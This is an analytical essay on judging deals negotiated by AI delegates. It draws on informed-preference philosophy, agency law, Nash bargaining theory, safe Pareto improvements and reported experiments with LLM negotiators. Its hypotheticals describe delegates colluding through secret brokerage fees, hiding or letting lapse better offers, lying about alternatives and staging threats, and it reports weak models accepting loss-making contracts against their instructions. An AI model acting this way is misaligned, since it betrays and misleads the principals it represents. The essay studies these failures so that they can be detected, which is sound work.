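People might rate a deal as fair to both sides even if their own agent could have done better, since $35 might be a fair price for a ruby even if $65 was available. Only 52 people finished the survey, so Anthropic could have missed a modest effect on satisfaction. The typical loss was only two or three dollars on an item, which many people wouldn't bother about, though it was about a fifth of the price of a typical item. Two colluding delegates who took a similar share would probably get good reviews.

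In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Sidgwick gave a more basic reason to distrust satisfaction. Some choices change what people want, so a man who never regrets an action may still have chosen badly. Sidgwick thought it made matters worse if someone lived to the end "the life of a contented pig" when he could have been something better. In a milder case from business, managers of a factory that always waits months for its machines may come to plan around the wait and stop thinking of faster delivery as something they could buy.

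Satisfaction can also be too low. Suppose the warranty is worth 3 to the buyer because there is a one in ten chance of a fault that the mechanics can't fix and that would cost the buyer 30. The delegate leaves the warranty out, and then the fault occurs. The buyer will be angry, although the delegate made the right choice.

A fully informed buyer would therefore need to know how likely different outcomes were, but not which one would occur. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, compares a person's satisfaction with what they would feel if they and their preferences were well informed. Since nobody can predict the future, he takes being well informed about it to mean having a list of likely scenarios with reasonable probabilities, based on the best information available. By that test, the buyer should not blame its delegate for the fault.

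### Consent and agency law

A principal's consent gives a deal authority, which its satisfaction doesn't. The buyer has a right to decide what it buys, including the right to decide badly. But its signature is poor evidence that the deal was good for it, because much of what it believed when it signed came from the delegate. The employees in *Project Deal* had agreed in advance to honour whatever their agents arranged, so they had consented to a sale of the ruby at $35 as much as to one at $65.

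American courts deal with part of this problem by attaching conditions to consent. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that an agent may do something that would otherwise be disloyal if the principal consents. For the consent to count, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect.

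A principal can also approve an act afterwards, but again must know what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a jury instruction for American federal courts, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. Under Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, which restates the same principle, a principal who knows the facts and is under no pressure can in effect remove the disloyalty from an agent's act by assenting to it.

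Even if the two delegates list their brokerage's fee in the contract and both principals sign, these rules would also require the delegates to disclose that the brokerage sends them clients. Either principal would surely want to know that before agreeing to pay.

The duty to disclose covers only facts that the agent knows or should know. If the buyer's delegate had never heard of the factory's mechanics and had no reason to ask, the buyer's consent to the draft is valid, even though the buyer gets 15 when it could have had 22. Valid consent can therefore clear a delegate of disloyalty even when the deal is poor.

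Broad contracts create a larger gap. DeMott describes a case in which the owners of a painting, supposedly by Théodore Rousseau, asked an auction house to sell it. Before the auction, a collector's representative questioned who had painted it. Without telling the owners, the auction house privately agreed that if the collector won, he could return the painting should an expert later decide it wasn't a Rousseau. The collector won, an expert decided that other people had painted it, and the collector sent it back. DeMott notes that if the owners had known about the agreement, they might have withdrawn the painting and avoided the damage to its reputation.

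The court sided with the auction house because the owners had signed a contract that let it cancel sales at its "sole discretion" if it thought a sale might create liability. The court reasoned that this included the right to promise a cancellation in advance. DeMott explains that such a contract takes the conduct outside the agent's duty of loyalty, so the agent doesn't need the specific, informed consent that the duty would otherwise require. Principals who sign a broad mandate can therefore lose much of their protection before the bargaining starts.

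The way a market works can also imply consent. In another of DeMott's cases, a photographer who specialized in babies sued the agency that licensed her pictures because it had also sought baby pictures from other photographers. She lost because such agencies are known to offer their customers a choice. Similarly, a buyer might be assumed to accept that its delegate also works for other manufacturers, but it could hardly be assumed to accept a secret arrangement with a brokerage.

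### How philosophers define an informed preference

Philosophers came to informed preferences by asking a different question, which was what makes something good for a person. Thomas Hobbes answered in the 17th century that people call good whatever they desire. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes the usual counterexample. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie, but eating it is not in his interests because he has recently become severely allergic to cherries and doesn't know it.

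Sidgwick noticed that knowing the facts may not be enough. Someone can drink champagne while knowing that it will disagree with him, because he foresees the effects but doesn't feel them in advance. Sidgwick therefore considered defining a person's good as what they would want now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and could fully imagine what each would be like. But he found it "somewhat paradoxical" to claim that people have anything so elaborate in mind when they talk about their own good, and he preferred a definition that also required their desires to be in harmony with reason.

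In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts at a suitable time. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. It excludes influence from anyone's prestige, rewards or punishments, and language that tells the person what to value. The buyer might go through its repair records a few times just before deciding on the warranty, with no salesperson in the room.

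Full information won't correct every bad preference, because some don't depend on a mistake about facts. Brandt accepted that a desire someone learned firmly in early childhood might resist all the evidence and would then count as rational. Sennett objects that, on this view, a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would have a rational desire to keep eating.

A fully informed person may have different tastes from the real one. Heathwood borrows an example from James Griffin, who had no taste for caviar. A Griffin who had sampled everything might love it, but serving it to the real Griffin would not benefit him. To solve this problem, Peter Railton, another American philosopher, proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what their fully informed self would want them to want, given their actual situation. The informed Griffin might enjoy caviar himself and still advise the real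 one to order something else. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses this as the "advice model".

Harsanyi's version is the easiest to apply to a deal. He defines informed preferences as those a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He imagines a man named Ron who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. B will do nothing for him, but medicine A would work. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, which he would choose if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi also excludes compulsions and preferences that people only pretend to have. A manager who insists on a premium warranty because it sounds sophisticated, and would be relieved to drop it, doesn't really prefer it.

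All four versions lead to the same answer about the machine. The buyer wants the warranty only because it expects repair bills, but its mechanics will prevent them. If it knew this, it would want fast delivery instead.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton wanted to explain what is good for a person in general, which includes comparing entire lives. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument, which starts from the claim that someone choosing between two lives has to know what each is like to live. Reading about them isn't enough, because people can get some of that information only through experience.

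So the informed self would have to live all the lives, and there seem to be two ways to do that. It could live them one after another and remember each. But someone who remembers being a famous surgeon would experience a monastery differently from a monk who has known little else, and so would never learn what the monk's life is like for the monk. Or it could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. It would then remember loving the monastery as a monk and finding the idea of living there absurd as a surgeon. Nobody has explained how it should combine those judgments into one.

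Connie Rosati made two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review of her article. One is that a person may not care what their informed self wants. The informed self needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt people. A person who lacks empathy may be no more moved by this empathetic stranger's advice than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

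Rosati also objects that such an adviser may be impossible. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy and one of deliberate insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Defenders have some replies. Norlin thinks that Rosati raises hard problems but doesn't prove that the adviser is impossible. Gwern rejects the assumption that the informed self must never make a mistake, since any way of judging lives may sometimes be wrong. A reader of Gwern's article suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, the two lives may not be comparable. That seems sensible for the lives of a surgeon and a monk.

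There is also a problem with the adviser's motives. Heathwood points out that a person's cultivated, informed self might despise the real person and wish them ill. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the adviser was supposed to explain what that is. Shemmer adds that an adviser whose own goals differ from the real person's needs some standard for adjusting its advice, which Railton's definition doesn't supply. The same problem arises with delegates, who may know more than their principals without being loyal to them.

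### A narrower standard

The objections of Sobel and Rosati barely apply to a standard that covers only the facts about the terms, the options and the delegates' conduct. To decide whether it should want the warranty, the buyer has to learn that its mechanics can do most of the repairs, and it can learn that without anyone living another life. Reading the repair records wouldn't change the manager's wish to make money for the firm, so the manager would readily accept the preference formed after reading them.

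Norlin noted at the time that Rosati's arguments apply to a person who knows everything about their options, and that Rosati might accept a definition that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, separates the *ideal* preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited mental abilities from the *informed* preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment. How much they need to know can depend on the choice they face. Fumagalli thinks the ideal version is untenable but defends the informed one.

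How the delegates behaved matters because it changes what the options are. In the scheme with the smaller brokerage fee of 18, the buyer paid 101 and gained 11, slightly more than the 10 it would have gained elsewhere. A buyer who knew only the terms and its own alternative would accept. A buyer who also knew that the 18 was paying for its delegate's referrals would see that the same package was available for less, and would demand it. Some principals would also object to the bribe itself. Harsanyi observes that people don't want to live in a fool's paradise, even one they could never tell from the real thing, and a principal may likewise care whether its delegate was loyal as well as what the deal was worth.

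One difficulty with even the narrow standard is deciding which facts are relevant. Fumagalli quotes the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, who argue that concepts such as "complete information" always contain a judgment about what ought to matter. For the machine, the obvious facts are what each term is worth to the buyer and what packages the seller could offer. The seller's reservation price is a trickier case. A buyer who knew that the seller would accept 82 for the best package would bargain harder, but its preferences wouldn't change, because it would rather pay 82 than 90 anyway, just as the seller would rather receive 102. Fully informed preferences can rank the deals for each principal, but the two rankings will always conflict over the price, so judging that a delegate settled for too little also requires a baseline.

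Preferences can also depend on how someone presents the choice. A buyer might decline the warranty as an optional extra for 12, but keep it if the quote includes it and offers 12 off for leaving it out. The facts are the same, so more information may not settle which choice is the informed one. Fumagalli discusses an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who treat one option as clearly better only if people never choose the other when both are available. If people sometimes choose each, the approach doesn't determine which is better unless one of the choices depends on a demonstrable mistake.

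A range of values is often enough to judge a deal. Suppose the buyer understands how the deal works and values the warranty at anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on how the question is worded. The seller needs at least 9 to cover the warranty's costs, so including it is a mistake anywhere in that range. If the range were 7 to 11, the answer would be unclear, and nobody should accuse a delegate of disloyalty for either choice.

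The deeper objections apply again when a deal changes the principal's life. A footballer deciding whether to join a foreign club can learn the wage, the length of the contract and how often the team changes its manager, but will find it much harder to know what five years in that country would be like. The player may also have different friends and ambitions by the end of them. An outsider can still use the narrow standard to check whether the agent concealed a better offer or took money from the club, but not to establish that the footballer should have stayed at home.

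Another philosopher, David Enoch, has asked why anyone who thinks that preferences determine what is good should want to correct them. People check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. This may be a serious problem for Brandt and Railton, but it isn't one for the buyer of a machine. The warranty saves a certain amount in repairs whatever the manager believes. The manager's preference is supposed to track that saving, so it makes sense to correct it. Fumagalli describes a similar view, held by the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, that the preferences of well-informed people who are good judges of their own interests are evidence of what is good for them. Such evidence is enough to judge a delegate by.

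### Asking the principal instead of overriding it

A delegate might conclude from these philosophers that it should ignore the buyer's instructions and get what the buyer would want if better informed. Fumagalli notes that Sugden and other economists object to informed preferences in general, arguing that they lead to unjustified paternalism. The worry is greater for a delegate than for an economist, because the delegate can commit the principal to a deal. A dishonest delegate could also use informed preferences as an excuse, since nobody can check what the fully informed buyer would want.

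But a standard can be used to judge a deal without authorizing an agent to act on it, and American agency law makes this distinction. DeMott writes that an agent cannot defend a disloyal act by showing that the principal would have consented if asked, that a reasonable principal would have consented, or that the principal profited. Otherwise, agents would be tempted to act disloyally in the hope that things would turn out well, and principals would lose the right to decide for themselves. She describes an agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute who decides what would be best.

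A delegate who thinks an instruction is mistaken should therefore ask about it. When the seller offers the warranty for 12, the buyer's delegate can write to the manager: "Do your mechanics already handle repairs on machines like this? If so, the warranty may save you only about 3." The manager can check with the factory in an afternoon. If the mechanics can do the work, the buyer will change the instruction itself, without the delegate overriding anyone.

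If the buyer still wants the warranty, the delegate should get it on the best terms it can. The buyer may know something the delegate doesn't, such as that two of its mechanics are about to retire, or it may have unusual priorities. Harsanyi thinks when people have considered the facts carefully, others have to accept their judgment about their own interests. He gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his painful last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A doctor who went by what most patients want would have misjudged what Freud wanted.

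The way a delegate asks also matters. A delegate who gets referrals from a repair company could list every machine that has broken down and leave out the mechanics. Brandt's conditions are a good guide here, since he wanted people to face the facts without pressure from someone's prestige or from loaded language. Shemmer suggests a test for advice from an informed self that also suits a delegate. The adviser should be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the person has good reason to trust. The buyer's delegate could explain the point about the warranty to the factory's chief mechanic, who would probably agree, but it would have more trouble explaining the brokerage.

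Asking takes time, and a delegate that asks about everything is not much use. How often it should ask depends on how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost. If the buyer is wrong about the warranty, paying 12 for it wastes 9. Even if the delegate thinks there is only a 10% chance of this, a question would save the buyer 0.9 on average, or $900, which is well worth one message. In *Project Deal*, most purchases were small and a question about every one would have been a nuisance, though a question about a snowboard might have been worth the interruption.

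Sometimes the principal can't be reached before an offer expires. DeMott explains that an agent must then interpret its instructions as it reasonably believes the principal would wish at the time it acts. If the buyer's delegate has strong evidence that the manager is wrong about the mechanics, it could ask the seller to hold the warranty at the same price for a week. If the seller agrees, the delegate can sign the rest of the deal, and the buyer can add the warranty later if it still wants it. If the seller refuses, and the buyer has clearly said it won't take the machine without the warranty, the delegate should buy the warranty and tell the buyer why it had doubts.

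## Alternatives to agreement and other baselines

Whether a deal is a Pareto improvement depends on the baseline. The deal with the brokerage fee of 18 left both principals better off than walking away, but it left the buyer 11 worse off and the seller 7 worse off than the same package at a price of 90 with no brokerage fee.

There are at least four reasonable baselines: no agreement, a deal already on offer, the deal the principals would have reached by themselves, and the deal two loyal and competent delegates would probably have reached. In the machine example, the draft can serve as the deal already on offer. Suppose the two firms' managers would have agreed on their own to slow delivery without the warranty at 84, and loyal delegates would have agreed to the best package at 90. The table shows which deals leave both principals at least as well off as each baseline, counting gains as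 a fully informed principal would.

| Deal | Gains (buyer, seller) | No agreement (10, 8) | The draft (15, 9) | Principals alone (16, 14) | Loyal delegates (22, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best package, brokerage fee of 24 | 8, 6 | no | no | no | no |
| Best package, brokerage fee of 18 | 11, 9 | yes | no | no | no |
| Best package at 101 | 11, 27 | yes | no | no | no |
| The draft | 15, 9 | yes | yes | no | no |
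| Best package, brokerage fee of 6 | 17, 15 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Best package at 90 | 22, 16 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With the fee of 6, the buyer pays 95 and the seller receives 89.

### No agreement

A fully informed principal would not accept a deal worth less to it than its alternative, so a good deal has to be worth at least as much to each principal as its own alternative. This is also the easiest comparison to make, because the buyer and seller each need to know only what the deal and their own alternative are worth to them.

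But a deal can beat both alternatives and still fail both principals. The draft beats both, but delegates who signed it knowing they could have had the best package at 90 would have left each principal 7 worse off.

Comparing a deal with no deal becomes less useful as the deal becomes more valuable. Delegates can waste or take almost all of the gain over the two alternatives and still leave both principals no worse off than without a deal. That gain is 20 for the best package. If the machine were worth another 50 to the buyer and the alternatives stayed the same, the delegates could take almost 70.

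### A deal already on offer

Once the principals have an offer or a signed contract, they can use it as the baseline for judging any change, as in Raiffa's post-settlement settlements. Each principal then needs to know only how the change would affect it, and doesn't have to value its alternative to agreement.

This comparison can't reveal anything wrong with the first deal. Delegates can exploit that by producing a poor draft and then "improving" it. If they move from the draft to the best package with a fee of 6, they can report that the buyer has gained 2 and the seller 6. A seller can do something similar alone, by asking for 105 so that 95 looks like a concession.

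### What the principals would have reached themselves

A principal that could have done better by negotiating for itself has wasted whatever it paid its delegate. If the managers would have got 16 and 14 on their own, the draft left both firms worse off than if they had hired no one.

However, a delegate that negotiates better than its principal can pass this test and still be disloyal. With the fee of 6, the delegates found the fast delivery that the managers would have missed, and took part of the gain for their brokerage. Principals often hire a delegate because they are bad at negotiating or have no time for it. If the managers would never have met, this baseline is the same as no agreement.

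It is also hard to know how a negotiation that never took place would have ended. A firm that used to buy its own machines can look at its old contracts, but a person selling a first house has no earlier sales to look at.

### What loyal delegates would have reached

The *loyal-bargaining baseline* comes closest to what a principal is entitled to expect from a delegate. Every bad deal in the table falls short of it for at least one principal. It is also the hardest baseline to establish, because it requires knowing both sides' figures and judging how two honest negotiators would have used them.

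The terms are easier to judge than the price. Two loyal delegates who knew their principals' values would probably have tried offering speed instead of the warranty, but they could reasonably have settled on many prices besides 90. The baseline is therefore a range of deals, and a price of 94 for the best package would not be evidence of anything.

An evaluator must also decide how competent the imaginary delegates are. The AI agents in AgenticPay missed much of the possible joint gain, so comparing every deal with the best possible one would cast suspicion on most honest delegates.

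### Nash's disagreement point

Economic theory offers some guidance on the price. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a negotiation if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully aware of each other's preferences. He started from what each would get if they did not cooperate, now called the *disagreement point*, and made three assumptions about the result:

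- no other available deal is better for both
- if some deals that they would not have chosen become unavailable, the result stays the same
- if their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally

Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all three is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. In his example, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. The product is 60, and no other swap has a higher one.

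When they can also pay each other, and money is worth about the same to each of them at the margin, the rule becomes simpler. They should choose the terms with the highest total and split the money gain equally. If the buyer and the seller of the machine would fall back on their alternatives, the product is

(112 − p − 10) × (p − 74 − 8) = (102 − p) × (p − 82)

This is highest at a price of 92, where each side gains 10 over its alternative. If the buyer's alternative improved from 10 to 16, the price would fall to 89, so a better alternative would help the buyer even if the buyer never used it.

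*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected Nash's rule, which he had set out without describing any haggling, to two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one model they want to agree because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, the outcome in both models approaches Nash's.

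### When an outside option matters

Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, distinguish two kinds of disagreement: *deadlock*, in which the parties bargain forever, and *breakdown*, in which one leaves for good and both take their best alternatives. They complain that economists who study wages routinely put the disagreement point at breakdown, when deadlock usually fits better.

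If the buyer and the seller haggled forever, both would get nothing. With the disagreement point at zero, Nash's rule divides the total of 38 equally, so each gets 19 and the price is 93. The alternatives of 10 and 8 don't affect the price. If the buyer threatened to leave for its lesser machine, the seller could ignore the threat, because the buyer would be giving up 19 to get 10.

This is the *outside option principle*, from work by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton. An alternative affects the outcome only if it is worth more than its owner would get by continuing to bargain. If the buyer's alternative were worth 16, the price would still be 93. If it were worth 22, the seller would have to match it, and the price would fall to 90.

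Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show how two people divide a sum of 1 when they take turns making offers. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ, which is a little less than 1. If the outside options are small, the person who makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). If the person who receives the first offer has an outside option worth more than δ/(1 + δ), they get exactly what that option is worth.

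The two people split the sum almost equally when δ is close to 1 and the same for both. If one is less patient, that person gets less. With very quick offers, the buyer's share is

seller's discount rate / (buyer's discount rate + seller's discount rate)

Suppose the buyer's production line is idle, so delay costs the buyer twice as much as it costs the seller. The buyer then gets a third of 38, or about 12.7, and the price is about 99.3. A buyer who expected 93 might suspect its delegate of collusion, when the price was actually higher because delay costs the buyer more.

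The principle also depends on when someone can leave. In Binmore and colleagues' version, people can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep them. Shaked found that if people can leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, as in quick deals over the telephone, several outcomes are possible, and the other side believes a threat to leave in only some of them. Binmore and Eguia add that breakdown is the right disagreement point if each side makes one final demand and incompatible demands end the talks for good.

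A rival bidder can make an outside option matter. If another customer offered the seller a deal worth 25, the buyer would have to raise its price to 99 to keep the machine. In Binmore and Eguia's version with two buyers and one seller, the buyer willing to pay more gets the goods at the highest price the other would pay, provided that price gives the seller more than bargaining would have.

Income during the talks matters in a different way, because the buyer doesn't have to leave to get it. Suppose the buyer could keep an old machine running for as long as the talks lasted, and this would be worth 6 in total if the talks never ended. Deadlock would then give the buyer 6 and the seller nothing. They would split the other 32 equally by agreeing on a price of 90, which gives the buyer 22 and the seller 16.

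These predictions assume that both sides know each other's figures, so they are rough guides for judging a real delegate. Still, a buyer with an alternative worth 16 should not assume that a loyal delegate would have used it to get a lower price, because splitting the gains over the alternatives gives a price of 89, while the outside option principle gives 93.

### How delegates can distort the alternatives

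A principal often learns about its alternatives from its delegate, who can make a bad deal look good by changing what the principal compares it with.

The simplest way is to hide an offer. Suppose another supplier offers the buyer's delegate an equivalent machine with fast delivery at 92, which would be worth 20 to the buyer. The delegate never passes this on, so the buyer still thinks its alternative is worth 10 and approves the deal with the brokerage fee of 18, which gives it 11. The buyer believes it has gained 1 compared with walking away, but it is 9 worse off than if it had taken the hidden offer.

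The delegate could also let the offer expire. If the offer is open until Friday and the delegate stalls until Monday, the alternative really is worth only 10 when the buyer has to decide. Even a fully informed buyer should then prefer a deal worth 11. To notice the loss, the buyer has to compare the deal with the alternative it would have had if its delegate had acted loyally.

A loyal delegate may let an offer expire too. Suppose the delegate expects a 70% chance of getting 25 from the first seller, and otherwise expects to fall back on 10. Waiting is then worth

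0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 = 20.5

on average, slightly more than the 20 on offer. If the talks go badly, the buyer should judge this decision by what the delegate knew on Friday.

Third, the delegate can understate the value of an alternative that the principal already knows about. It might claim that the lesser machine would need repairs costing 8, leaving the alternative worth only 2. Even the deal with the fee of 24, which leaves the buyer with 8, would then look like a gain of 6.

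The delegate could tell the other side the same lie. If the two sides split the gains over their alternatives, the price would rise from 92 to 96. If the outside option principle applies, the price would stay at 93, but the buyer could still accept a worse deal later because of the false figure. Delegates who want the talks to fail can exaggerate an alternative instead. For example, a lawyer paid by the hour might be too optimistic about a trial, and the client would turn down a good settlement.

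Threats can also make an alternative worse. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to include them. Suppose the seller's delegate threatens to stop supplying parts for the buyer's other machines, reducing the buyer's alternative from 10 to 4. A deal worth 8 would then be better than no deal, but calling it a gain would credit the seller's delegate with removing a danger it had created. The buyer should compare the deal with the 10 it had before the threat. If the two delegates had arranged the threat together, the buyer's delegate could present the bad deal as a rescue.

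### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals can sometimes be sure of improving the outcome of a negotiation even when they can't predict how their delegates will negotiate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert, and trusts the representative's judgment more than its own.

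Each representative can also choose whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so sending an army is better whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore send armies by default, and if both demand the desert, they fight a terrible war.

The parliaments can instead agree to forbid their representatives from sending an army and require them to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The parliaments might pay the representatives according to these imaginary results. The table lists Aliceland's result first.

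| Who demands the desert | Real result by default | Result the new instructions tell representatives to assume | Real result under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choices and the same rewards as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, the two countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Otherwise nothing changes, so the parliaments don't need to know how likely war was.

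Write Γ for the original game, Γ′ for the game under the new instructions, Π for the outcome that the representatives produce, and u for the principals' real payoffs. Then Γ′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if

u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for every principal with certainty. Since Π(Γ) is what the representatives would have done under ordinary instructions, the baseline is their default play.

The proof in this example assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context can matter in real life. A diplomat might demand the desert more readily when no army is involved, despite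 being paid as if there were one.

For a sense of the size of the gain, suppose each representative makes a demand with probability 1/4, which is the game's only symmetrical equilibrium. War then has a probability of 1/16, and each country expects 0.75. Under the new instructions, each expects

0.75 + 4/16 = 1

Each parliament's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise, Aliceland could send an army against an unarmed Bobbesia. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when instructions can refer to each other, neither principal gains by abandoning a safe Pareto improvement, as long as default play gives each at least what it could guarantee itself.

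The firms in the machine example could do something similar. They could agree that if the talks fail, the best package will go through at 92, leaving them with 20 and 18 instead of 10 and 8. Their delegates would still have to bargain as though failure meant 10 and 8, perhaps because the firms pay them on that basis. Otherwise, a buyer's delegate who faced a price of 101 and knew that failure would produce a price of 92 would make sure the talks failed.

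Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives have no interests that conflict with their principals', which is the main limitation for judging collusion. If the default is a deal that two disloyal delegates would have made, improving on it guarantees very little. Raising gains from 8 and 6 to 9 and 7 would be a Pareto improvement on that default, but both firms would still do better by walking away.

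### Later work on safe improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies principals who do have beliefs about what the other side will do. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

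In their solution, each assistant runs a program that can read the other's code. If the two programs would clash, they check whether both accept the same better outcome, such as the third slot, and switch to it if they do. Under mild assumptions, mainly that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate, each principal prefers to use one of these programs. Each is also willing to renegotiate at least until both sides get the lowest payoff they could have had in any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the scheduling example.

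This floor is useful when few deals are possible. It wouldn't help the buyer and the seller of the machine, because some deals on the Pareto frontier leave one of them with no more than its alternative.

Payments can make safe improvements possible in more situations. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. In every other case, their payoffs add up to 6. The players first agree what they will really do after each pair of symbolic choices, then make those choices. If both choose "dare", they play one of the harmless outcomes instead, which raises their combined payoff by 24. They can't keep this gain, because then they would be more willing to dare.

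The players can instead sell the right to that 24 to an outsider before the game. If the outsider thinks each player will dare with probability 1/6, the right is worth

24 × 1/36 = 2/3

The players share this amount whatever happens, so it shouldn't affect their choices. If they do dare that often, their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. The outsider takes an ordinary gamble and must not be able to influence the players.

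Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Safe improvements were much more common when the players could combine symbolic choices with payments. But there are often several safe improvements, and each player may prefer a different one. Choosing between them is another bargaining problem, with the original game as its disagreement point, and payments tended to make that problem harder.

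*Surrogate goals* apply the idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent gives her something. Bob can have his agent treat a threat to burn $100 as equally serious. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses, she burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed. This works only if the agent reacts to both threats in the same way and Alice believes that it will.

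Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested four ways to build such an agent in 101 scenarios. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning or a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the agent's other behaviour. Principals could therefore soon have delegates that bargain as if a harmless outcome were harmful, which safe Pareto improvements often require.

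### Using an equilibrium as the baseline

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared AI delegates with an exact prediction of what rational bargainers would do. In their setting, a shop buys goods that cost the supplier 30 each and sell for 60. The shop's delegate knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the supplier's delegate knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

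Both delegates know each side's discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, for example, profit is worth 10% less for each round of delay. The prediction is an equilibrium in which each side acts in its own interest and learns what it can from the other's offers. It is a strict version of the loyal-bargaining baseline, because it assumes that the delegates bargain perfectly but that the supplier's delegate doesn't know the demand in advance.

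Liang and Xu used this baseline to separate three things a delegate can do: create value, transfer it to the other side, or destroy it through delay or a loss-making contract. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the core experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model played against itself.

The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before any deduction for delay. The strongest model from each company captured 98.9% on average, and the weakest captured 91.0%. Of the 4.6 percentage points that the agents missed overall, 2.9 came from poor terms, 1.1 from failed talks and 0.6 from contracts on which one side made a loss.

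The AI agents took 2.98 rounds on average, when rational bargainers in equilibrium would have taken 1.25. After the deduction for delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. A round between AI agents takes seconds, so a real firm would rarely lose that much. Liang and Xu describe the 66.2% figure as a stress test.

The loss-making contracts are more worrying because the agents had instructions to reject them. None of the strongest models accepted one, but the weakest model from each company did in 19.2% of cases on average. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. Because the alternatives were worth zero, comparing each contract with no agreement would have caught all of these losses. The same comparison would have missed the poor terms, the delay and any unusual split of a profitable deal.

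The split depended heavily on the model. When models played against themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The split also depended on patience, but less than in equilibrium. When the seller was much more patient, AI buyers got 40.2%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, AI buyers got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium.

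In both cases, the delegate in the stronger position gave away more than 20 percentage points of the profit. All nine models moved the split towards the middle, even though the experiment gave them no favours to trade. Their ordinary behaviour is therefore a fairer baseline for the price than the equilibrium, which might lead a principal to conclude that its delegate had gone easy on the other side.

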